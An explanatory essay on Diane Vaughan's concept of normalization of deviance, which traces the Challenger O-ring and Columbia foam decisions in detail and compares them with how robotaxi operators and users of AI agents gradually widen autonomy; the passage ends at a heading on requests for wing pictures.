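# Normalization of deviance as an explanation of how robotaxis and AI agents are given more autonomy

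## What the account claims and where it is applied

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization repeatedly reinterprets departures from its own standard as acceptable, until they become the standard. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Before the accident, NASA had repeatedly approved launches despite damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets. Investigators also applied the idea to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, because over the years NASA came to tolerate pieces of insulating foam breaking off during launch. Pilots, security specialists and people who write about artificial intelligence have since adopted the phrase, often using it more loosely than Vaughan intended.

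Robotaxis are cars that carry passengers with no human driver, and the companies that run them keep adding to the places and conditions in which they may drive. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or company software, and its users may let it do more on its own as they get used to it. In both cases, people could gradually come to accept far more risk than they would have agreed to at the start, even though no single decision was meant to have that result. This is called drift. Normalization of deviance is one cause of drift, but there are others, so a rise in risk doesn't prove that deviance has been normalized.

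### A change in what people believe

Vaughan's claim concerns belief as much as behaviour. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a short piece from her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, quotes the journalist Jerry Useem's summary, in which circumstances that people had classed as "not okay" slowly become "okay". Useem adds that the insiders thought things were fine and were not pretending to be calm.

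The word "deviance" can mislead because it is an outsider's word, usually applied after an accident. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that conduct which looked deviant to investigators, to the press and at first to her had been ordinary, and within the rules, for the people doing it. The initial deviation was in the hardware. An anomaly is an observed result or behaviour outside what the design or the approved standard predicted, and engineering organizations have routines for spotting anomalies, analysing them and signing off on them. Normalization happens inside those routines, which is a large part of why the people carrying them out find it hard to see.

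Vaughan gives three causes for why the belief takes hold and lasts, and she thinks none would have been enough alone. First, repeated decisions to carry on build up a shared sense that the risk is acceptable. Second, production pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors makes delay costly and makes compromises between safety and cost look like normal professional life. Third, division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it, so the people who could intervene have no reason to. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy.

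### Four conditions

Vaughan reconstructed a sequence of decisions that ran the same way each time. An anomaly appeared as a possible sign of danger, engineers analysed it, and the organization redefined it as an acceptable risk. Taken out of aerospace, the sequence gives four conditions that a case has to meet:

1. There was a standard. Before the event, somebody had settled what the system should do, or where and how it might operate.
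2. People noticed a departure from it. A fault that nobody saw is a failure of detection, which is a different problem.
3. They judged the departure acceptable. They may have done so formally, through a waiver (a recorded decision to proceed although a requirement is not met), or simply by looking at the matter and carrying on.
4. That judgement became the baseline for the next one. The baseline is the standard against which people judge a new anomaly, and it can be either the original standard or the last level they accepted.

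The standard loosens mainly because the baseline moves, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a robotaxi company's approved standard allows ten unexplained stops per thousand trips. Engineers find twelve, study them, see no harm and accept twelve as the new limit. The next batch has a little over fourteen, another rise of a fifth, which again looks modest. After five such rises the company tolerates about 25 stops per thousand trips, two and a half times the original figure, though the engineers never considered a rise of more than 20 per cent at any one meeting. If they had kept comparing each batch with ten, they would have seen a rise of more than 70 per cent by the third meeting.

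Raising a limit can be the right decision, because early standards are often guesses, and an organization that finds its first guess too cautious should change it. A case that meets the four conditions therefore shows only that an organization has shifted its standard by accepting departures from it. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the new level is dangerous.

### What the term leaves out

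People often use "normalization of deviance" to mean knowing rule-breaking. The literature on corporate crime calls this kind of rule-breaker an "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the gain from a violation against the likely penalty and goes ahead. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan accepts some evidence that such people exist. In the Ford Pinto case, executives compared, in writing, the cost of redesigning a car with a figure for the lives that would be lost in accidents without the redesign. But she objects that researchers have assumed the model far more often than they have tested it. She cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

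Vaughan herself had expected to find managers who broke rules out of calculation. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls picking NASA as a typical case of misconduct and then finding something else in the archives. The difference matters in practice because heavier penalties may stop a calculating manager but will do little to stop one who sincerely thinks nothing is wrong.

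Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart from conduct alone, so they need records from the time. Managers who hid a breach from their colleagues probably knew it was one, while those who circulated it, argued about it and signed a waiver probably thought it was acceptable. The categories can also overlap. Vaughan points out that a settled belief that something is acceptable helps to explain real misconduct too, because it insulates people from the harm they are doing.

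Normalization of deviance is also commonly confused with individual complacency. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) introduces the idea through a driver who checks messages at the wheel. Nothing happens, so the driver does it again, and eventually it becomes routine. The psychology is real, and something like it happens inside organizations. But nobody else has approved the driver's habit or built a procedure on it, and it ends when that driver stops. In *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (Stoltz, 2018), Vaughan described the production of a cultural belief in acceptable risk, driven by forces far removed from the engineers' decision-making. One way to distinguish this from individual complacency is to imagine replacing everyone involved. In the case Vaughan studied, staff changed over the years but the decisions continued as before, so she concluded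 that firing or moving people would not prevent another accident.

Some cases fall between complacency and normalization. The security specialist Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, takes the idea from an article by a pilot, Ron Rapp, about a Gulfstream jet that crashed on take-off in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures and checklists. The accompanying definition, from Vaughan, includes "some kind of organizational acceptance", so the pilots' behaviour counts as normalization rather than complacency if the people who trained and supervised them knew they were skipping checks and had stopped minding.

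A single bad decision is different from normalization of deviance. If a manager sends a fleet of robotaxis into snow they have never driven in, on one night of heavy demand, the decision is reckless, but it rests on no earlier acceptance and sets no precedent unless somebody repeats it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes a gradual slide with a long incubation period, and the length matters because it leaves time to step in. She attributes the failure to step in partly to the kinds of warnings people get. Some are mixed, with a bad result followed by several good ones, and others are weak because the circumstances look unlikely to recur. Warnings that come often enough become routine, and people start to read them as a sign that the machine is behaving as expected.

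### Robotaxis and AI agents

The operating envelope is the range of conditions, tasks and permissions within which a system may act. For a vehicle, engineers call it the operational design domain, and it includes the roads, hours and weather in which the car may drive. A robotaxi operator widens the envelope by adding to any of these, by opening in a new city, or by removing a human safeguard, such as the employee behind the wheel who is ready to brake. Normally the operator first revalidates the system, which means gathering new evidence that it is safe in the wider envelope.

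For example, a company whose robotaxis carry passengers around a city centre in dry weather might want to run them in the rain too. It tests the cars on wet days with an employee at the wheel and finds that they sometimes brake hard for the spray behind a lorry. Engineers review the recordings, find that no car came close to a collision, and approve driving in light rain. That decision may be sound. It becomes normalization of deviance if the braking fell outside the approved standard and, the following winter, the company judges braking in heavy rain against what it accepted in light rain.

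An AI agent's envelope consists mostly of permissions, such as which files it can read, which accounts it can use and what it can do without approval. The envelope widens when someone changes a setting or gives the agent a new credential, such as a password or an access key. For example, a bookkeeper might use an agent to sort invoices and write to suppliers. At first she has to confirm every email. After two weeks of clicking yes, she turns on auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without a person confirming each action. A month later she gives it the login to the firm's accounting system because copying figures by hand is tedious. The two changes take perhaps a minute in total, and they let the agent do things that nobody in the office has tested it on.

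So far this is drift, and it may be nothing more. If the agent has done nothing odd, no one has accepted an anomaly, and if the firm never said who should check outgoing messages, it had no standard of its own to depart from. The case would be different if the firm required a person to check each message, the agent wrote to the wrong supplier, and the bookkeeper's manager heard about it but let auto-approval stand. If a colleague then asked for the same setting for payments and got it on the grounds that the emails had been fine, all four conditions would hold.

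Revalidation takes time and money, and it tends to leave records such as a test plan, results and the name of whoever approved them. A configuration change may leave only one line in a log. An outsider can ask a robotaxi company what evidence it gathered before it opened a new district, even if the company declines to answer. An agent may have gained autonomy through settings that several people changed at different times, with no single decision to ask about. That makes Vaughan's account harder to apply to agents, but it doesn't make agents safer.

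The contrast between robotaxis and AI agents is one of degree, since a careful firm can put every new credential through a security review and a robotaxi operator can release a software update on thin evidence. Formal review may not prevent normalization of deviance either. In Vaughan's case, reviewers at several levels approved each acceptance of the anomaly because they depended on analysis from the same teams that had already accepted it. A review's value depends on which baseline the reviewers use and whether anyone brings them evidence from outside the team.

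### Who has made the comparison

Before the idea was applied to robotaxis or AI, it had spread from academic sociology into public debate and policy, as *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to companies that trust the output of language models, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the laboratories that build the most advanced models. The meaning has become looser as the idea has spread. Willison, a software developer, explains "deviance" as ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing standards, which is closer to knowingly breaking rules than what Vaughan's evidence showed.

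The idea is applied more loosely to road vehicles. Flight Safety Australia, for example, illustrates it with a driver using a phone, while the disasters that Barkett and colleagues compare with AI involve a spacecraft, a nuclear reactor and an airliner. Vaughan developed the theory from more than 122,000 pages of NASA's own documents, and it is harder to apply to robotaxi operators in the same way because most of their internal documents are private.

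Vaughan could read those documents because there had been a disaster and a presidential commission had the power to demand them. People who know that a disaster happened will also find warnings throughout the events before it, and Vaughan thinks this hindsight skewed even the official inquiry's choice of witnesses. But if she is right that drift takes years, there should be signs of it while it is happening, which raises the question of whether people can recognize it before an accident.

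## How each accepted O-ring anomaly set the standard for the next launch

The space shuttle launched with a solid-fuel booster on each side. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor had four stacked steel cases, and the joints between them had to hold in burning gas. At each joint, the rim of one case fit into a U-shaped groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap between the metal surfaces, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat.

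Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty outward and compress the air in front of it, which would force the primary O-ring tightly into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary would seal the joint in the same way. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. Under NASA's June 1977 requirements, most shuttle systems had to be able to survive one failure. The original standard for the joint was therefore that the rings would have no heat damage and the backup would work.

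In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan divides the sequence of decisions that led away from that standard into five steps: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of the added risk, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. Each flight then became part of the evidence for the next review.

Most of the reviewing and accepting took place in the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings before each launch. Thiokol certified in writing that its motors were ready. Managers at Marshall examined the case, then sent it up through the shuttle programme office in Houston to NASA headquarters.

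### 1977 to 1981: the joint opens

In September 1977 engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure bent the two sides of the joint apart by as much as 0.052 inch (1.3 mm), although the engineers had calculated that it would press them together. Because of this movement, which they called joint rotation, the metal squeezed the O-rings less tightly just when they needed to seal.

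Thiokol's engineers didn't think joint rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to check it. Engineers at Marshall disagreed strongly. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was unacceptable, and he recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

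In 1980, a NASA certification committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with propellant at 40°F to 90°F (4°C to 32°C). NASA's booster staff answered that the existing and planned tests were enough, since Thiokol had fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tighten the joint. The committee approved the motor that September. In November, NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

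By the time the shuttle first flew in April 1981, NASA had accepted a joint that opened under pressure, although the design had called for one that closed. It reasoned that the O-rings could seal the gap.

### 1981 to 1983: the first erosion and the missing backup

Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch (1.3 mm) on the second flight, in November 1981. The damage was in a field joint, one of the joints that crews put together at the launch site, and no field joint on any recovered booster showed deeper erosion. By the original standard, the joint had not worked as designed. Yet nobody raised the damage at any level of the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

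Vaughan's cycle fits this episode poorly, because there was hardly any official acknowledgement or acceptance. Thiokol investigated and concluded that holes in the putty had let a jet of gas through to the ring, but the managers carried on. Vaughan's explanation for the lack of alarm is that the shuttle was experimental and many of its parts had anomalies on every mission, so one more damaged component didn't stand out.

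New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup. On 17 December they changed the rating to plain "Criticality 1", which meant that the crew's lives depended on the primary ring alone. The joint no longer met the 1977 requirement, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other NASA officials told the Presidential Commission that he did so to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and recalled that people in the programme considered the booster one of the least worrisome parts of the shuttle.

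Thiokol and NASA justified moving the baseline from two seals to one by pointing to the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a single O-ring in each joint and an excellent record. The comparison was weaker than it looked because the insulation from neighbouring Titan cases met tightly and took most of the pressure, while the shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them.

Many people still believed that the secondary O-ring would work as a backup after NASA had changed the joint's rating. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying with one seal, said later that he had thought the joint was still rated 1R, the category for parts with a backup. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, assumed that the secondary ring would fail only if the parts fit together unusually badly. Later reviews used this more reassuring view as their baseline instead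 of the official rating.

### 1984: a limit for acceptable damage

In February 1984 flight 41-B returned with erosion in one field joint and in one of the joints where the motor meets its nozzle. This time the organization completed all five steps. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking the erosion. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch (2.3 mm) from a primary ring. In the laboratory, a ring with a simulated loss of 0.095 inch still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, well above the pressure in a firing motor. Marshall concluded that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches, and headquarters agreed on 30 March to fly the next mission while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle flew a week later, and another field joint showed signs of heat.

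In three years the acceptable amount of erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inch. The deepest cut the engineers had tested was 0.095 inch, which left a margin of less than 6 per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a loss of 0.125 inch that a ring survived in later tests. When the Commission's Alton Keel pointed out that NASA had based its decision in the readiness reviews on 0.090 and 0.095, Mulloy accepted that the margin between those two figures was smaller.

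Meanwhile, a safety check was making the erosion more common. Before a flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure for field joints in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. In the first nine flights, at the lower pressures, inspectors found only one damaged field joint. After the change, more than half of the missions had field-joint damage. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent as the test pressure went up.

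Brian Russell of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that the company had realized that checking the seal could increase erosion. Thiokol and NASA accepted some extra erosion in order to confirm the seal, which they could do only because they had stopped treating erosion as a failure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme by 1986, later searched the anomaly reports that Marshall had sent to his office. He told the Commission that Marshall had not been logging O-ring erosion because it did not classify it as an anomaly. Engineers define an anomaly as a departure from what they expect, so once they had predicted up to 0.090 inch of erosion, a loss of 0.050 inch did not count as one.

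### January 1985: the cold launch

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas damaged joints in both boosters. In two field joints the gas got past the primary ring, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, found the grease between the rings as black as coal.

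He was concerned about timing, because the ring has to close the gap before the gas destroys it. In most earlier cases, a jet of gas had cut into a ring that had already sealed. On 51-C, the gas had blown past rings that were still moving into place, when it removes rubber much faster. Thiokol's maximum of 0.090 inch was based on the primary ring sealing, so it didn't cover this kind of damage.

Mulloy asked for a full history of the erosion, and Thiokol gave its most detailed analysis so far. The company concluded that cold had made blow-by (gas getting past a ring) more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It judged the condition "not desirable" but still "acceptable". It noted that the cold spell was the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat look unlikely.

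The 18-page briefing had been cut to a single chart by the time the case reached headquarters on 21 February, and the chart didn't mention temperature. This is an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had officially ruled out the backup two years before. It also referred back to the 1984 review, so NASA was judging the new damage against its last decision to accept damage.

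### Spring and summer 1985: a launch constraint, waived each time

Thiokol then tested how cold affected the rubber by squeezing an O-ring between metal plates and moving the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not recovered when engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. During a launch, the secondary ring had far less time to seal. Russell told Marshall in August that it would probably seal if the primary failed within 0.17 seconds of ignition, but that it had only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds.

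Worse damage had already occurred in warm weather. Flight 51-B launched on 29 April 1985 with its joints at 75°F (24°C). When Thiokol took apart one of the nozzle joints in June, engineers found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch (4.3 mm), almost twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch.

In July Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under Marshall's rules meant that a problem had to be solved before the shuttle flew, unless there was sufficient reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that the constraint required his team to show at each review whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". The baseline was now the damage seen on earlier flights, rather than the design or even a fixed depth of erosion, so each O-ring that returned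 damaged widened the range of damage his team could accept at the next review.

NASA and Thiokol blamed the 51-B failure on a leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, which had let the putty hide a bad seal. They raised the test pressure for later nozzle joints to 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, said that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints should at least be suspect. Mulloy replied that crews already tested the field joints at 200. His answer addressed the leak check but not her wider point, that a calculated maximum had turned out to be wrong.

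Some of Thiokol's engineers had lost confidence in the accepted position by then. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president on 31 July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical problem but still concluded that it was safe to fly. The Commission thought that what headquarters learned in this briefing was enough to require a fix before the next flight.

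Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but its members complained of delays, and one manager began a report in October with the word "HELP!" In December the company asked NASA to close the erosion problem in the tracking system although the repair was not ready. Asked why, Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy testified that this was an error, but because of the closure, the constraint didn't come up at the review for Challenger's last flight.

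Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised the amount of erosion it would accept for flight as it saw more erosion, even when the primary ring had not sealed. Mulloy agreed. The physicist Richard Feynman, also on the Commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) the next morning. Worried engineers at Thiokol prepared charts and presented them by telephone at 8:45 that evening to managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

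That figure was the temperature of flight 51-C, which had suffered the worst blow-by in a field joint. The engineers regarded 51-C as a warning, but it was also the coldest flight that had returned safely, and they used its temperature as the lower limit of their experience. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch were basing their argument on the last level that NASA had accepted.

Others on the call had different temperature limits in mind. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the official launch rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. The rules contained no limit for the joints. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, believed that the motor was supposed to be qualified from 40°F to 90°F. During a break in the call, Mulloy answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought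 this absurd, because so much fuel would hardly cool during a few hours of extreme cold. He testified that he could understand why NASA objected to 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F.

Mulloy complained that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April. This was both production pressure and an argument from precedent, and 24 successful launches made that argument powerful.

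Others also challenged the evidence for the limit. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to separate good flights from bad ones. Boisjoly replied that he had seen the blow-by on 51-C himself and it was much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. McDonald admitted to the Presidential Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", though they suggested that cold made blow-by worse and the forecast temperature was far outside Thiokol's experience. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

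Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said a management decision was needed and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then settled on two arguments. The first was that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal. Compared with the 0.053 inch lost in 1981, the factor was about 2.4. The second was that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed, which again relied on the backup that NASA had removed from its official rating in 1982. At about 11 o'clock Thiokol recommended launching.

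Lund told the Presidential Commission that in earlier reviews his company had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The data had not changed during the evening, but they were inconclusive, and doubt about the O-rings is enough to stop a launch only if the contractor has to show that it is safe, rather than that it is unsafe.

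The NASA managers remembered the call differently. Hardy thought it was much like many other discussions of flight readiness, and Mulloy denied that anyone had ordered Thiokol to reconsider. Lund said he recognized the reversal only several days later. These accounts are compatible if nobody set out to change the rule, which would fit Vaughan's theory.

The shuttle took off the next morning with its joints at an estimated 31°F (−1°C). The Presidential Commission found that the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right motor. The shuttle was destroyed 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people aboard died.

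### What the existing data could have shown

On the night of the call, the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared when the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the nineteen inspected flights at 66°F or above. The boosters from a twentieth flight in the warmer group sank and could not be inspected. These counts cover only field joints. Nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather, which may partly explain why the effect of temperature was hard to see.

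In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used data from the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters to estimate the chance of O-ring damage at each temperature. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to yes-or-no results, and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They then combined this with estimates of the further steps by which damage could lead to disaster, and estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C).

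The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had launched below 53°F, so it extends the curve 22 degrees beyond the data. The three statisticians also knew which joint had failed and that cold was the suspected cause, while the people on the call had many other possible explanations for the erosion. But the flight records the statisticians used already existed on 27 January, and a simple plot of all the flights would have strengthened Boisjoly's case. NASA had little interest in this kind of analysis. The agency's former head of reliability said, "Statistics don't count for anything," according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

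The estimates also show why the engineers could not meet the reversed burden of proof. With a 13 per cent chance of disaster, a launch at 31°F would still succeed about seven times in eight, so no engineer could have proved beforehand that the seal would fail. The engineers' own limit of 53°F also looks less safe, because the estimated risk is already 2 per cent at 60°F, or one lost shuttle in fifty launches, and would be higher at 53°F on the same curve.

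### Following the rules

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Whether any of them knowingly gambled is still disputed. Vaughan disagreed with the Commission on both the facts and their interpretation, and concluded that the accident was caused by a mistake, not misconduct.

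Much of the testimony supports Vaughan's view that the participants kept to the rules. NASA held the readiness reviews on schedule, and Thiokol put its final recommendation in writing. Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about the engineers' objections because he judged that no launch rule had been violated, no waiver was necessary and the matter belonged at his own level. The clearest evidence against her view is the launch constraint of July 1985, which NASA's rules required Marshall to report to the programme office in Houston. The Commission found that the office apparently never knew of it. Vaughan's conclusion that the participants approved the launch by following NASA's procedures is therefore more convincing for the final night than for every step before it.

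## Why warnings about foam did not change decisions before Columbia

The space shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and a coat of insulating foam kept ice from forming on it. Two struts joined the tank to the front of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Workers shaped thicker foam by hand into wedges, called bipod ramps, over the fittings for these struts. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of the left ramp broke away and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the orbiter broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

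NASA had known since the first shuttle flight in 1981 that the shuttle's external fuel tanks shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of how NASA came to accept this. It also uses emails, logs and transcripts to trace the warnings engineers raised during Columbia's last flight.

### From forbidden debris to routine repairs

NASA's design requirements did not allow foam or anything else to come off the critical part of the tank during launch, except material that heat would normally wear away. Since engineers expected no serious debris, the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles had to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US penny dropped from one foot (30 cm).

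Columbia came back from its first flight with so much damage that technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing it for launch if they had known the tank would shed so much debris. But Columbia had landed safely, and later flights also landed safely with the same kind of damage. On average, an orbiter returned with 143 marks in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and flew again after technicians repaired them.

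NASA came to treat foam loss as a repair job partly because of how it closed problems. After a large piece of the ramp came off in June 1983, NASA recorded an "in-flight anomaly", which had to be solved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter. There is no mention of any correction to the foam in the launch documents.

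By 1990 reviewers described foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do between flights. In March 1992 the shuttle launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. That June, foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, and two NASA offices closed the case. One called the damage an "accepted risk", a known threat that NASA would tolerate, and the other said foam loss was not a safety issue. In 1993 managers closed two more anomalies because the foam loss was "in-family", or within past experience.

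Because NASA judged foam loss against past flights, each new loss could make the next one look more normal. Columbia returned from a flight launched in November 1997 with 308 marks, 109 of them over an inch, which was too many to count as "in-family", or within past experience. Engineers thinned the foam and added vent holes over the next nine flights. Managers closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", but the Board found that this was only the level NASA was used to. The engineers had worked hard on the problem, but by then they were trying to bring foam loss back to its usual amount instead of eliminating it.

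The Board counted seven foam losses from the left bipod ramp and none from the right. Only 72 of the 113 shuttle flights had pictures good enough to show the left ramp, so it lost foam on about one in ten of the flights that could be checked.

| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 × 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Anomaly, closed after engineers blamed trapped gas |
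| June 1992 | About 26 × 10 inches | Two anomalies, closed for different reasons |
| October 1992 | 8 × 4 inches | Unnoticed until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 × 3 inches | Unnoticed until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 inches | No anomaly recorded |
| January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches | Anomaly recorded after the loss of Columbia |

Debris had already endangered a shuttle in December 1988, when insulation from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis, left 707 marks and knocked off a tile. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate, and the commander told the Board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Columbia carried no arm in 2003, and managers did not ask its crew to inspect the wing.

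### The loss of October 2002

The piece of foam that came off on 7 October 2002, during flight STS-112, dented the foam on a ring joining the tank to one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly, as NASA had after every earlier loss of bipod foam it had noticed. Instead, a board chaired by the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, gave the tank's engineers an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a remedy.

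Unlike an anomaly, an action did not have to be closed before the next launch. The engineers' answer was due on 5 December, after the planned launch of STS-113 in November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight, STS-107, which flew after STS-113 despite its lower number.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never dangerously damaged an orbiter, that the ramp design had not changed and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The design had changed, and the rest of his argument, even if true, meant only that the ramp was as likely to lose foam as before.

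NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of avoiding another loss of foam from the same area at 99 per cent. It counted only the 61 flights since the last known loss, which left out three earlier losses. Counting all four known losses against the roughly 70 flights with usable pictures would have given a risk of nearly 6 per cent.

Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety at NASA headquarters, questioned the claim that foam was not a safety issue. The reviewers agreed to call it an accepted risk, then approved the flight. The new label was more honest, but NASA neither changed the tank nor updated its hazard analysis. Programme rules did not require the reviewers of Columbia's flight to discuss an open action, and their documents contain no discussion of the October foam loss.

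Linda Ham, a senior manager who had attended the STS-113 review, reread the argument while Columbia was in orbit. "Rationale was lousy then and still is", she wrote to Dittemore. Neither had questioned it at the review. She could see that the argument was poor and still thought foam was unlikely to endanger Columbia, which suggests that managers did not simply believe what the reviews had established.

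### A deadline for the space station

Production pressure came largely from the International Space Station, which was over budget and behind schedule. To regain the confidence of the White House and Congress, NASA planned to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which would complete the core of the station's American part. The date looked achievable when managers set it in 2001. Technical problems and other delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, NASA needed ten shuttle launches in less than 16 months to meet it.

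Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date. In monthly briefings to NASA's administrator, more than half the slides typically dealt with how many days of slack were left before the launch. By December, programme managers expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target date. Some senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure. Staff disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported them.

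The deadline gave managers a reason to label the foam loss an "action" rather than an "anomaly". If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the station crew waiting for it would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit, and Node 2 would also have been late. But no document in the Board's account shows that anyone chose the label for that reason, and the Board concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" such decisions.

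During Columbia's flight, Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers responsible for the flight, and was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission. On 21 January she told colleagues that there was little anyone could do about foam damage during the flight. She was interested instead in whether NASA had been right to keep flying after earlier foam losses. If it had not, the next launch would have to wait.

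Despite schedule pressure, managers would delay flights for weeks over a fault they recognized as dangerous. In the summer of 2002 the programme grounded every orbiter after finding technical problems during maintenance, and the Board thought the programme had handled them well. But after years of safe landings, managers already believed that delaying flights because of foam would gain little.

### Three requests for pictures of the wing

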